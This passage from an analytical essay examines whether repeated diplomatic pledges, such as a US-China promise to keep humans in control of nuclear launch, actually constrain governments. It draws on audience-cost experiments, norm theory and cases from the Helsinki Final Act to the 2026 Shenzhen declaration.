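A good excuse also reduces the penalty for backing down. In 2012 Matthew Levendusky and Michael Horowitz repeated Tomz's experiment and found a penalty of about 22 points. Among respondents who were told that the president had backed down because of new information, 39 per cent approved of him, compared with 33 per cent for a president who had stayed out from the beginning. That difference was small enough to be due to chance.

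All of these presidents failed to do something they had threatened. A pledge of human control is a promise not to do something, and Levy, McKoy and colleagues (2015) tested broken promises of that kind too, in *Backing Out or Backing In?* Their historical example is Abraham Lincoln, who promised in his first inaugural address not to invade the seceding states and sent an army into Virginia a few months later. They recruited 2,226 Americans online and told some of them that the president had promised to stay out of a war and then joined it. To isolate the effect of breaking the promise, they compared him with a president who had threatened to go in and did. Similarly, they compared a president who had broken a threat to go in with one who had promised to stay out and did.

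| What the president did | Approval | Approval of a consistent president with the same outcome | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threatened force, then stayed out | 29% | 51% | −22 |
| Same, citing new information | 65% | 51% | +14 |
| Promised to stay out, then used force | 41% | 53% | −12 |
| Same, citing new information | 51% | 53% | −2 |

People punish a leader for breaking a promise of restraint, but only about half as much as for an empty threat. Levy and colleagues suggest that respondents took the promise to apply only for now, or assumed that a president who changed his mind about going to war must have learned something. They found that people were 8 points more likely to assume this about the president who went in after promising not to than about the one who backed out of a threat.

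A government that wanted to automate its launch system could cite new information, such as better software or faster missiles on the rival's side. On these results, that excuse would remove most of the domestic penalty for breaking the pledge, and perhaps all of it, since the last difference in the table could be anything from a loss of 9 points to a gain of 6. The excuse in the experiment was also strong because respondents were told that military experts agreed with the change. A president whose generals refused to endorse an automated launch system would not have that support.

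The penalty for backing down doesn't seem to depend much on partisanship. *Is There a Trump Effect?*, a 2019 experiment, found that respondents punished both Donald Trump and Barack Obama for empty threats, and that either could reduce the damage by saying he had acted in America's interest.

### Broken agreements

Two experiments studied situations closer to pledges between states. In a 2008 study of opinion on an embargo against Burma, Tomz found that people who heard that the embargo would violate international law were 17 points more likely to oppose it. In *Promises or Policies?* (2012), the draft of an article published in 2014, Chaudoin asked whether a broken agreement bothers people who already have a view on the policy.

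His respondents, about 3,500 Americans, read about a US company that was losing customers to a cheaper European maker of metal brackets. All of them read that the president had imposed import restrictions that would save American jobs. One group also read that the restrictions violated trade agreements and that Europe would sue at the World Trade Organization. In that group, 58 per cent approved of the president, compared with 68.8 per cent of those who read no counter-argument.

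Chaudoin then split the respondents by their opinion of free trade. Among people with no opinion, the violation lowered approval from 73.5 to 59.5 per cent. Among supporters of free trade it fell only from 57.6 to 52.4, and among opponents from 95.2 to 88.9. He concludes that most of the punishment comes from people who don't care much about the policy either way. That is plausible, but the evidence is weak. None of the three drops was significant at the 5 per cent level, and the groups were small enough that the differences between them could be due to chance. Among people with no opinion, an empty argument that the restrictions would have "adverse consequences" alone lowered approval by 7.6 points.

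If Chaudoin is right, a pledge adds least where the public already agrees with the policy, as it usually does when a government restates one. Americans who dislike the idea of machines launching missiles would be angry with a president who allowed it whether or not he had promised Beijing anything. The promise would sway people who had never thought about the subject, but only if they heard about it. In the experiments, the researcher tells participants about the pledge, but in politics an opponent or a newspaper has to find it in an old summit readout and persuade people that it matters.

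A follow-up with about 500 people tested three reasons they might disapprove of breaking a trade agreement. Some read that Europe would retaliate, others that a court would rule the restrictions illegal, and others that the country would be going back on its word. Each reason lowered approval by 10 to 12 points, but the effect of going back on its word just missed statistical significance. Only that reason applies to the Lima sentence, because no court can interpret it and neither side attached a threat to it.

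Nomikos (2019), in *Why Audiences (Mostly) Don't Care about Reputation in Foreign Policy*, doubts that even this reason is about the country's reputation. He and Nicholas Sambanis told some Americans about a foreign leader who made an empty threat, and they disapproved of him too, although his bluff could not harm America's reputation. Nomikos thinks that people dislike inconsistent politicians in general, and that in foreign policy they mostly punish leaders who seem incompetent. In his experiment, seeming incompetent accounted for a 28 per cent drop in approval. He defines competence as achieving the outcome people want or expect. By that standard, voters would judge an automated launch system by whether it worked, and in most years nothing would happen.

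Voters may even prefer that a leader break a commitment if keeping it would cost them money. In *Trade Rage*, Casler and Clark found that Americans disapproved of a president who threatened to raise tariffs but generally supported him when he backed down. Bearce and Cook (2015) describe the results of research on whether citizens punish broken commitments as "somewhat mixed", and later experiments haven't made the answer much clearer. Dropping a restated pledge probably carries a small domestic political penalty, which a competent press office could reduce further.

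### Leaders without elections

Xi Jinping may face consequences for breaking a promise even though he doesn't face voters. In *Autocratic Audience Costs* (2008), Jessica Weeks argued that many authoritarian leaders answer to a small group of insiders, such as senior party officials or a military council, who can remove them. This restrains a leader only if the insiders can act together against him and foreigners can see that they can. Her exceptions include dictators who control appointments and the security services so completely that nobody dares to organise.

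The first description fitted China better under the collective leadership of the 2000s than it does today. Xi has abolished the presidential term limit, filled the top party bodies with allies and purged a series of senior generals. He would probably face few consequences for changing his mind about a sentence in a readout. But an officer who proposed an automatic launch system would have to contradict something Xi had personally affirmed, which could end the officer's career. A leader's pledge in a system like China's may therefore constrain his subordinates much more than it constrains him.

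The rival's view of these costs matters too. Snyder and Borghard argue that authoritarian governments don't understand democratic audience costs as the theory requires. Chinese planners may discount the anger that American voters would supposedly feel at a broken pledge. Such a cost could still restrain a president, but it would do little to reassure Beijing.

### Whose reputation suffers

Legal scholars have relied more on reputation. Guzman (2008) argued in *Reputation and International Law* that states keep their word without a police force partly because they want other states to believe their next promise. He complained that nobody had explained in detail how a state gains or loses a reputation for compliance. For a pledge between two nuclear powers, the useful question is how far the damage to reputation from breaking it would spread.

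Damage to a government's reputation may not spread far from one subject to another. George Downs and Michael Jones argued in 2002 that states have several reputations at once. A government that ignores an environmental agreement may still look like a reliable military ally, because other governments can see that its reasons for ignoring the agreement don't apply to the alliance. Trump withdrew the United States from the nuclear agreement with Iran on 8 May 2018, while international inspectors were reporting that Iran was complying. Five weeks later Kim Jong Un still met him in Singapore to sign a statement about North Korea's nuclear weapons, though Kim may have trusted Trump less because of Iran and asked for more as a result.

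The damage may also not carry over from one government to the next. Rachel Brewster, another legal scholar, points out that Guzman and most of his colleagues attribute reputation to the state, although governments make the decisions. If foreign officials blame a broken promise on Trump, a later president's promises will lose less credibility, and Trump himself will lose only the trust he would have needed while in office. Brewster adds that a government may want to be known for different things. If it used force to stop a genocide without the UN Security Council's permission, it might gain a reputation for acting on conscience and lose one for obeying the law.

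One more broken promise would do little to damage China's reputation with the United States, or the United States' with China, because each already has a long list of the other's broken promises. This holds even though they expect to deal with each other for decades, which ought to make reputation matter more between them than between countries that seldom deal with each other. Breaking a promise about something as frightening as an automatic launch system would provoke a stronger reaction, but the rival would be reacting to the system itself, and would have done so without a promise.

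A pledge makes retaliation a stronger deterrent only if it makes a response more likely or harsher, for example by helping a government win support from allies who would otherwise have stayed out. Chaudoin notes that states can threaten to punish one another outside any agreement. If China learned that the United States had handed launch decisions to software, it would change its own forces to meet the danger, not to punish a broken pledge.

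### Orders, budgets and laws

Inside a government, a pledge becomes harder to reverse when officials write it into documents that other officials have to obey. For example, a defence ministry might issue a directive that bars any design that lets software release a weapon, and cite the president's promise as the reason. Engineers then write specifications that assume a person at a console, the budget office funds the console, and training schools teach crews to use it. Ten years later, a minister who wants an automatic system needs a new directive, new specifications and new money, and has to explain to each office why the promise no longer applies.

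How hard it is for a government to reverse the policy behind a pledge depends on the document that sets it. A US president can revoke a predecessor's directive in a day. A ban in an annual spending bill lasts a year unless Congress renews it, and repealing a permanent statute takes a majority in both chambers and the president's signature. Congress has also legislated on human control of nuclear weapons.

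The Lima pledge can easily get too much credit here, because American officials could have written every one of those documents based on the 2022 Nuclear Posture Review alone. The Chinese equivalent would be a military regulation, and Beijing doesn't publish its regulations on nuclear launch.

### Agreements that are easy to leave

Governments often choose not to make a promise harder to break, even though they know how. Charles Lipson, in *Why Are Some International Agreements Informal?* (1991), gave several reasons. An informal agreement is quick, it avoids ratification by a legislature, and its parties can change it when circumstances change. It also attracts less attention, so breaking it is less embarrassing. In *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance* (2000), Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal compared agreements by how strictly they oblige the parties, how precise they are and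 how far they let an outside body interpret them. The Lima sentence would score close to the bottom on all three.

Chaudoin cites Abbott and Snidal's argument that legal commitments are costly to break partly because people at home make plans that depend on them. A manufacturer who builds a factory because of a tariff treaty will lobby hard to keep the treaty. Nobody has made a similar investment because of the Lima sentence, and if anyone stands to make money from a change of policy, it's the companies that would sell the software.

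Binding agreements aren't permanent either. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which limited American and Soviet missile defences, required a party to give six months' notice before leaving. George W. Bush gave notice in December 2001, and the United States left the following June. The treaty's legal force delayed the withdrawal and obliged him to announce it in advance. The Iran agreement gave even less protection. The State Department had told Congress in 2015 that it was neither a treaty nor an executive agreement, only a set of political commitments, and Trump ended American participation without asking Congress.

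A new president can abandon a promise made in a readout without even announcing it, just by no longer mentioning it. If he goes further and breaks it, he escapes most of the audience cost because he never made the promise, and his supporters may enjoy seeing him discard something of his predecessor's. In the experiments, the same president makes and breaks the promise, so the audience cost they measure is probably higher than a successor would face.

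After Biden left office, his promise remained as a record that Beijing can quote and in whatever instructions officials had written by then. Inertia probably protects it better than either. A successor who doesn't want to automate anything gains nothing by renouncing the promise, and doing so would also release China. The promise can therefore last for years without active support, but nobody would be ready to defend it if someone wanted to get rid of it.

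### The 2015 promise on commercial hacking

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping announced in Washington that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the online theft of trade secrets to help its own companies. This was already American policy, since a directive Obama issued in January 2014 barred American intelligence agencies from collecting foreign commercial secrets for that purpose. China had always denied doing it, so officially Beijing was restating its policy too. American prosecutors and security companies said that Chinese practice was very different, so the pledge potentially required a large change from China and little from the United States.

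Chinese hacking did fall. FireEye, an American security company, reported in June 2016 on 72 groups that it suspected of working from China. It had recorded more than 60 break-ins by these groups in February 2013, and fewer than five a month by May 2016. But it dated the start of the decline to the middle of 2014, more than a year before the presidents met. Another security company, CrowdStrike, said in October 2015 that it had detected attempts to hack American technology and pharmaceutical firms in the three weeks after the announcement, starting the day after it.

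In May 2014 the US Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions on anyone who profited from stolen trade secrets. At the end of August, less than four weeks before Xi's visit, The Washington Post reported that the administration was preparing to use it. Xi sent his security chief to Washington for urgent talks, and the two sides agreed on a text in time for the summit. Xi was also reorganising his armed forces and cracking down on corruption, so he had his own reasons to stop officers from hacking on the side. Some of the apparent fall in hacking may be due to hackers leaving fewer traces as they improved.

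The threat of sanctions explains the timing of the pledge better than any wish to avoid breaking a promise does. Beijing faced a large *T* that had nothing to do with the pledge, and it made the pledge to avoid the sanctions without admitting guilt. The pledge may still have had some effect of its own, since it gave Chinese leaders a formula to hand down to the agencies and set up regular meetings at which American officials could raise particular cases.

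The restraint didn't last. In March 2018 the US Trade Representative reported that Chinese intrusions into American companies had continued. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said China had gone well beyond the limits of the deal. In December American prosecutors charged two Chinese hackers whom they linked to the Ministry of State Security, and the Justice Department accused Beijing of breaking its 2015 commitment. By then the Trump administration had imposed tariffs on China for several reasons. A threat of economic punishment restrains a government less once the punishment has begun, because the government can no longer avoid it by complying.

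The pledge did make the accusation easier, because American officials could quote Xi instead of complaining only that China had done something the United States disapproved of. Britain, which had obtained a similar promise in October 2015, made the same complaint. But neither government seems to have changed Beijing's behaviour by pointing to the broken promise. Conditions also favoured punishing a broken pledge, because break-ins, unlike changes to launch software, leave evidence on the victims' computers, companies hire investigators to look for it, and the US government had sanctions ready.

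### A moratorium older than its promises

The United States last exploded a nuclear weapon on 23 September 1992. Congress had just voted to suspend testing, against the wishes of George H. W. Bush's administration, and the resulting law banned all tests after September 1996 unless another country tested. Bill Clinton extended the suspension and in 1996 signed the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which the Senate rejected three years later. The treaty has never taken effect. Since then American governments have repeatedly promised to continue their existing policy of not testing, most formally in September 2016, when the five recognised nuclear powers jointly stated that a nuclear explosion would defeat the treaty's purpose.

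On 30 October 2025, shortly before he met Xi in South Korea, Trump wrote on social media that he had instructed the Pentagon to start testing nuclear weapons "on an equal basis" with other countries, beginning immediately. Russia had just tested a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-powered torpedo, but neither test involved a nuclear explosion. It wasn't clear whether Trump meant nuclear explosions or missile test flights, which the United States already conducts regularly.

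Three days later Trump's energy secretary, Chris Wright, whose department is responsible for the warheads and the Nevada test site, explained the plan on television. He said the planned tests were system tests, in which engineers check the other parts of a weapon without a nuclear explosion. Trump kept saying that Russia and China were testing in secret and that the United States would test too. China called on Washington to keep to the moratorium. Vladimir Putin ordered his officials to prepare proposals on whether Russia should get ready to test, and Dina Titus, a Democrat who represents Las Vegas in Congress, introduced a bill to prevent any American nuclear test explosion. The United States had not carried one out by early 2026.

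Trump's retreat, if it was one, followed the pattern Snyder and Borghard describe. He had used a word vague enough that his officials could satisfy it with something they were already doing, so nobody could prove he had backed down.

The promises of 1996 and 2016 don't seem to have influenced him much. The practical obstacles look more important. According to the Energy Department's planning documents, a fully instrumented test would take two to three years to prepare. Since the 1990s the weapons laboratories have spent billions of dollars a year on computer simulation and on experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, and every year their directors report on whether the weapons still work. A president who ordered an explosion would be overruling programme managers who had long told their superiors they didn't need one. The gain was also small, because the United States has already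 carried out more than 1,000 tests, far more than China, and a new round would help Beijing catch up.

The moratorium is therefore better evidence that bureaucratic costs grow with time than that the promises created them. Congress began the suspension by law, and the laboratories built their programme around working without test explosions. The promises may have contributed indirectly, because a government that kept promising not to test had a reason to keep paying for the alternative.

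The 1992 law allowed American tests if another state tested after September 1996, so its ban lapsed when India exploded several devices in 1998. The political excuse for testing has also grown. In February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, a senior State Department official, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had secretly carried out an explosive test in June 2020. China rejected the accusation, and the organisation that monitors the test ban said its sensors had not detected a nuclear explosion at the time. A president who decides to test can tell Americans that he has new information, which in Levy and colleagues' experiment removed almost all of the penalty for breaking a promise of restraint.

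## How repeated pledges become norms

Governments also keep to policies without working out what they would lose by dropping them. Officials may think that dropping a policy would be wrong, or may never consider it. Political scientists explain both cases by norms. Finnemore and Sikkink's *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998) defines a norm as a standard of appropriate behaviour for actors with a given identity. Norms differ from other rules because people feel they ought to follow them and disapprove of those who don't.

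Nobody can observe a norm directly, and behaviour is a poor guide to it. If no government lets a machine launch nuclear weapons, the reason may be a norm, or it may be that the software isn't good enough. Finnemore and Sikkink therefore look at how governments justify themselves. For example, the United States explained why its forces had to keep using land mines in South Korea. They argue that it would not have needed to do so without a growing norm against mines. By this test, an excuse is evidence that a norm exists, though a norm that leads only to excuses has little effect on behaviour.

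### What a restated pledge adds at each stage

Finnemore and Sikkink divide the life of a norm into three stages. In the first, emergence, a few people or governments try to persuade others to adopt a standard. Many international norms start as domestic ones, as women's suffrage did in a handful of countries. A pledge that restates existing policy can help at this stage by turning one country's policy into something it asks of others. Paul Dean, for example, could point to the American, British and French promise of 2022 when he asked China and Russia for a similar statement.

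In the second stage, the cascade, governments adopt the standard under pressure from other governments, even if nobody at home is demanding it. They want to look legitimate and to avoid standing out or being shamed. A fair objection, from adambrown.info's study notes *Finnemore and Sikkink*, is that a leader who wants legitimacy at home must be responding to some demand there. Finnemore and Sikkink found that a cascade rarely starts before about a third of the world's states have adopted the norm, and that it also matters which states they are.

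A pledge that restates a state's existing policy can start a cascade of other pledges. Suppose ten states watch one another. State A declares a standard unprompted. State B already meets the standard but has never said so. C will declare once it has seen two other states do it, D once it has seen three, and so on up to J, which waits for nine. If B stays silent, C never sees a second declaration, and A remains alone. If B announces what it already does, C follows, then D, until all ten have declared. B's pledge doesn't change B's own behavior, yet it leads eight other states to declare. But if C had needed to see three declarations instead of two, no other state would have followed B.

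The ban on land mines became a norm in something like this way. About 60 governments supported a ban by May 1997, and more than 120 signed the treaty that December. The United States, Russia and China opposed it, and Petrova, who studied the bans on land mines and cluster munitions, argues that such norms can spread because great powers oppose them. Human control of nuclear launch is different, because only nine states have nuclear weapons. France, Britain, the United States and China had promised it by the end of 2024, and a promise from Russia would now matter more than a hundred more from countries without nuclear weapons.

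In the third stage, internalisation, lawyers, officers and officials build the standard into rules and training until nobody argues about it. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that conforming to such a norm draws no reaction, not even praise. A pledge can contribute if officials copy it into regulations. Otherwise it adds little. Leaders don't use summits to reaffirm that their countries won't bring back slavery, and repeating a pledge therefore suggests that the norm has not yet been internalised.

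Finnemore and Sikkink based these stages on existing research, which covers norms that spread more than norms that died early. The stages are therefore better for describing successful norms than for predicting which norms will succeed.

### Caught by one's own words

A government doesn't have to believe in a standard for its words to cause it trouble. Schimmelfennig, in *The Community Trap*, asked why the European Union opened an accession process with ten Central and Eastern European countries in March 1998, although several members had good reasons to keep them out. His answer has four steps:

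1. Governments commit themselves to a principle while it costs them nothing. From the 1950s the members of the European Community said that integration was meant for all of democratic Europe. Soviet control of the eastern half meant that no country there could take up the offer.
2. Circumstances change, and the principle becomes expensive. After 1989 poorer countries with large farming populations wanted to join, and they would have a claim on the Community's budget.
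3. Those who want the principle applied quote it. The applicants, and the members who supported them, justified enlargement by what the Community had always said about itself.
4. The reluctant governments find it awkward to refuse, because they would have to admit that they had never meant it or explain why it didn't cover this case. They give way, or they agree in public and stall.

Schimmelfennig calls the third step rhetorical action, and political scientists call the result rhetorical entrapment. In his later book, *The EU, NATO and the Integration of Europe* (2003), he writes that the Community had continually confirmed its commitment and that this made effective shaming possible. Each confirmation restated existing policy and required nothing new of the members at the time. This is the best argument for repetition, because a principle that governments have repeated for forty years is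 harder to dismiss as a careless remark.

Andrew Moravcsik and Milada Vachudova gave a more ordinary explanation in 2003, arguing that enlargement served the members' long-term interests by bringing them markets and stable neighbours at a modest cost. If they are right, the reluctant governments were less bound by their past pledges than they appeared.

The tactic is still in use. Ukraine applied to join the European Union five days after Russia's full-scale invasion began, and Volodymyr Zelenskyy pressed the Dutch government to say publicly if it saw no place for Ukraine in the EU. *Can rhetorical action open the door to the next EU enlargement*, from Leiden Security and Global Affairs, treats this as a typical case. *Rhetorical action in a liberal international order in crisis*, a set of short essays with a reply by Schimmelfennig, reports strong overall support for the theory, but its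 contributors want the theory's limits defined more clearly now that populists compete for power and enlargement has become a partisan issue.

Entrapment has a limit that matters for nuclear pledges, because it depends on a government wanting the approval of a group that shares the principle. EU members belong to such a group and meet every few weeks. Washington and Beijing do neither, and either could ignore the other quoting its pledge back to it. Third countries or a government's own officials may be best placed to hold it to the Lima sentence.

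### The Helsinki Final Act

The best-known case of governments being held to their own pledges involved leaders who cared much less about Western opinion. On 1 August 1975 the leaders of 33 European countries, the United States and Canada signed the Helsinki Final Act. Soviet leaders mainly wanted Western governments to accept that nobody would change Europe's borders by force. In return they agreed to a principle on respect for human rights and to provisions on family visits, emigration and the work of journalists.

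The human rights principle was not new to Moscow. The Soviet constitution of 1936 promised freedom of speech and assembly, and the Soviet Union had ratified the UN's International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights in 1973. The Final Act was also not a treaty. Foreign Minister Andrei Gromyko reassured uneasy colleagues by telling them, "We are masters in our own house," according to the memoirs of Soviet ambassador Anatoly Dobrynin.

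Soviet newspapers printed the full text of the Helsinki Final Act. In May 1976 the physicist Yuri Orlov and a few other dissidents founded a group in Moscow to collect evidence that the government was violating it, and similar groups appeared in Ukraine, Lithuania, Georgia and Armenia within a year. In January 1977 more than 240 Czechoslovaks signed Charter 77. They asked only for rights that their government had already confirmed at Helsinki and printed in its own collection of laws, and they described how it ignored them.

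Daniel Thomas describes in *The Helsinki Effect* (2001) how the dissidents' reports reached Western campaigners and the US Congress, which set up a commission on the Final Act in 1976. Western diplomats then raised individual cases at review conferences in Belgrade, Madrid and Vienna. By the late 1980s, Thomas argues, Mikhail Gorbachev and his fellow reformers had come to see compliance as one of the conditions for better relations with the West. That made repression harder to justify and gave more freedom to act to the opposition movements that took power in 1989.

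Sceptics point out that the police at first suppressed the Moscow group. A court sentenced Orlov to seven years in a labour camp, and in September 1982 the three members still at liberty closed the group down. Stephen Kotkin argued in *Uncivil Society* (2009) that organised opposition was tiny everywhere except Poland. He thought the regimes fell because their own elites had lost confidence, owed more to foreign banks than they could repay and could no longer count on Soviet tanks. Dissidents had also used the tactic long before Helsinki. In December 1965 demonstrators in Moscow's Pushkin Square held up banners asking the authorities to respect the Soviet constitution.

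Sceptics of the Helsinki Final Act's influence are more convincing about 1989 than about 1976. Gorbachev faced a failing economy and would probably have sought better relations with the West without the Final Act. But the Helsinki groups took their name and method from it, and it is hard to see what else would have led people to form them in five Soviet republics within a year.

The Soviet Union had accepted much the same rights in legally binding form two years before the Helsinki Final Act, with far less effect. Ordinary readers could find the Helsinki text in their newspaper. The agreement also gave 34 other governments a reason to ask questions, and it led to conferences where they could ask them. A restated principle can do more than the original if it reaches new people and gives them somewhere to complain. The Lima sentence reached the newspapers, but the two presidents set no date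 for reviewing it.

### What the numbers show about human-rights treaties

Because one famous case can mislead, researchers have used statistics to test whether governments behave better after signing human-rights treaties. Oona Hathaway's *Do Human Rights Treaties Make a Difference?* (2002) started the dispute with data on 166 countries over nearly forty years. She found that governments that had ratified treaties did not consistently have better records than those that hadn't, and in some cases had worse records than otherwise expected. She argued that ratifying a treaty earns a government praise, which can reduce the pressure for real change.

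| Study | Evidence | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| Hathaway (2002) | 166 countries, five areas of rights | Ratification often goes with no improvement, sometimes with worse conduct |
| Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui (2005) | 153 countries, 1976–1999 | Ratification alone doesn't help, but links to international campaign groups do |
| Simmons (2009) | Several treaties, by type of government | Improvement in countries that are partly democratic or changing, little elsewhere |
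| Fariss (2018) | Abuse scores corrected for stricter monitoring | Ratification goes with better conduct |

Governments signed human rights treaties without meaning to comply, yet campaigners used the signatures to put pressure on them. Emilie Hafner-Burton and Kiyoteru Tsutsui called this "the paradox of empty promises". In *Mobilizing for Human Rights*, Beth Simmons explained why such pressure works in some countries and not in others. Stable democracies mostly respected the rights already, while in stable dictatorships nobody could sue or protest. In countries between these extremes, a treaty gave citizens a reason to act and a chance of succeeding.

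Two problems make these findings hard to trust individually. The first is that governments choose which treaties to sign, the selection problem raised by critics of compliance studies. Christopher Fariss found the second in the scores researchers give countries for their abuses. These scores are based on annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department, whose investigators have looked harder and counted more kinds of abuse over time, so the same conduct gets a worse score in 2000 than in 1980. Because more countries had ratified treaties by 2000, ratification appeared to be associated with more abuse. When Fariss corrected for the change in reporting, he found that it was associated with less.

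Hathaway's most pessimistic result is therefore doubtful, but her explanation may still be right about some governments. Simmons's result is the most useful for judging a nuclear pledge. She found that promises worked where citizens could use them, and hardly any American or Chinese citizen has the information or legal standing to challenge how their government would launch its missiles.

### How strong is the nuclear taboo?

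The norm most likely to restrain nuclear weapons is the one against using them. Nina Tannenwald argued in *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007) that fear of retaliation can't fully explain why the United States hasn't used them since 1945, because for years it could have done so with little risk of a nuclear reply. Her evidence includes the frustration of officials who wanted the option. According to the notes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, President Dwight Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would somehow have to destroy the taboo surrounding atomic weapons, which suggests that it was constraining them.

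In *Atomic Aversion* (2013), Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how far ordinary Americans share the nuclear taboo. Respondents read that terrorists were building a nuclear bomb in Syria, and chose between a conventional and a nuclear strike on the laboratory. When both had a 90 per cent chance of success, about 19 per cent preferred the nuclear strike. When the conventional strike's chance fell to 45 per cent, just over half preferred the nuclear one.

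Sagan and Valentino followed this with a harsher scenario in *Revisiting Hiroshima in Iran* (2017). In it, the United States was at war with Iran, and the president could either invade, which would probably kill 20,000 American soldiers, or drop a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city and kill 100,000 civilians. About 56 per cent preferred the bomb. When they raised the number of civilian deaths to two million, support fell only to about 48 per cent, and almost 60 per cent still said they would approve if the president dropped the bomb.

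Later experiments have qualified these results without overturning them. A 2022 comparison by Janina Dill, Sagan and Valentino also found substantial support for nuclear strikes among people in Britain, France and Israel. Lisa Koch and Matthew Wells found that Americans who read a vivid description of what the bomb would do were less willing to use it. When Charli Carpenter and Alexander Montgomery repeated the Iran experiment in 2020, fewer people supported the bombing if the questions drew their attention to the laws of war. This suggests that written rules affect judgements mainly when people are reminded of them.

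Respondents in these studies knew the odds and the death toll, and they did not have to live with the consequences. Officials might choose differently. Reid Pauly examined records of war games from the Cold War and found that the American strategists and officials who played them were very reluctant to use nuclear weapons. The taboo may therefore be strong among the few people who would decide, even if it is weak among the public whose anger is supposed to restrain them. It clearly hasn't reached the third stage, where nobody would consider the alternative, so leaders who repeat that nuclear war must never happen are not stating something everybody takes for granted.

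### One sentence since 1982

In 1981, Leonid Brezhnev said that only someone bent on suicide would start a nuclear war in the hope of winning it. Reagan said in a radio address in April 1982 that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." Many people doubted that his administration believed this, and a month later The New York Times reported on a Pentagon plan for prevailing in a long nuclear war. When Reagan and Gorbachev put Reagan's sentence into a joint statement in Geneva on 21 November 1985, the pledge restated what leaders on both sides had already said.

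| Date | Who affirmed the sentence | What else they affirmed or promised |
|---|---|---|
| November 1985 | Reagan, Gorbachev | Not to seek military superiority, and to speed up talks on cutting nuclear arms by half |
| June 2021 | Biden, Putin | To begin a dialogue on strategic stability |
| January 2022 | The five nuclear-weapon states of the Non-Proliferation Treaty | That their weapons serve defence and deterrence and target no other state, and that they want progress on disarmament |
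| November 2026 | Trump, Xi, Putin | To hold a dialogue on nuclear risks and proliferation |

The 1985 statement may have helped create the conditions for the INF Treaty of December 1987, as Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* claims, but the two governments had been negotiating over intermediate-range missiles since 1981. The treaty became possible in February 1987, when Gorbachev stopped insisting that any deal also limit American missile defences. Reagan and Gorbachev repeated the pledge in their statement at the signing summit.

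In 1985 Reagan and Gorbachev said that a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought. Repeating this was easy, but governments didn't always agree to do it. Russian officials said they had proposed repeating it from 2018 onwards and that Trump's first administration had declined. Biden and Putin affirmed it in Geneva in June 2021, and China, France, Russia, the UK and the US did so jointly on 3 January 2022. Fifty-two days later Russia invaded Ukraine. On the first day of the invasion Putin warned that anyone who interfered would face consequences they had never experienced, and within the week he had put his nuclear forces on a special alert. In September he threatened to use every weapon available to defend Russia and said he was not bluffing.

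Putin's nuclear threats are weaker evidence that the pledge is worthless than critics claim. The five leaders promised that nobody should fight a nuclear war, but none of them promised not to threaten one. All five governments rely on such threats for deterrence, and Russia hasn't used a nuclear weapon in Ukraine. However, the pledge forbids little, since Putin could make his threats without breaking it.

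Other governments used the sentence against Putin. In November 2022 Biden and Xi met in Bali, and the White House reported that they had repeated that a nuclear war should never be fought and can never be won, and had opposed any nuclear threat in Ukraine. The Chinese summary left that out. Two days later the leaders of the G20, which includes Russia, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". Earlier that month, after weeks of foreign alarm, Russia's foreign ministry had publicly confirmed its commitment to the January statement. By Finnemore and Sikkink's test, Russia was justifying itself because it recognised a norm.

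William Burns, then director of the CIA, said that December that the concerns Xi and India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, had raised were having an effect on the Russians. Moscow depended on trade with both countries, so it had reason to listen whatever words they used. Repeating the familiar sentence may have helped Xi object without taking Ukraine's side. The threats continued, and in November 2024 Putin approved a doctrine that widened the circumstances in which Russia might use nuclear weapons.

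### The Shenzhen declaration

On 19 November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin held their first three-way summit, in Shenzhen, China, and issued a joint text. Xinhua published it as *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026) and the White House as *U.S.-Russia-China Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026). The fourth and last point repeats the 1985 sentence and promises a dialogue "on reducing nuclear risks and preventing the proliferation of nuclear weapons". The other three concern reform of the United Nations, supplies of refined fuel and the limits of international courts.

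Croucher (2026), in *Trump, Xi, and Putin's warless peace declaration*, a line-by-line reading for Newsweek, noted that the three leaders named none of the wars then under way and that the promised dialogue had no date, venue or agenda. He added that by the time they reaffirmed the sentence, China had built up its arsenal to more than 600 warheads, Trump had ordered a return to nuclear testing, and New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic weapons, had expired in February. Eyal (2026), in *Why the world faces a new nuclear arms race*, likewise objected that all three countries were still upgrading and expanding their forces. Putin told reporters that the declaration set no ambitious goals and that nobody would be forced to comply with it, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

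Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association in Washington, called the reaffirmation "useful but woefully insufficient". In the association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), he compared it with the January 2022 statement, in which the same three countries, with Britain and France, had also said they wanted progress towards a world without nuclear weapons. He added that a dialogue was not new either, since the five had been holding one since 2010 without tangible results on arms control.

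Defenders gave more weight to who had signed. Alexandra Zubenko, deputy director of the PIR Centre, a Russian nuclear policy institute, called the text a positive signal, according to the Russian newspaper AiF's *Эксперт Зубенко оценила соглашения лидеров РФ, США и КНР по ядерным рискам*. She said that specialists had repeatedly urged leaders to reaffirm the principle, and that drawing China into a three-way format was a considerable achievement given its usual reserve. The European Council on Foreign Relations' *From declaration to feasibility* described the nuclear language as modest but welcome, and suggested that it could lay some political foundations for more substantial talks.

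Common Dreams' *Horror, Horror*, an opinion article, went further and attacked the American newspapers that had mocked the summit, including The Wall Street Journal, which had dismissed the text as "diplomatic pabulum". The article points out that the three countries hold about nine-tenths of the world's nuclear warheads. That is a good reason to want them to talk, but it doesn't make the sentence more effective.

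### Whether repetition strengthens a norm or wears it out

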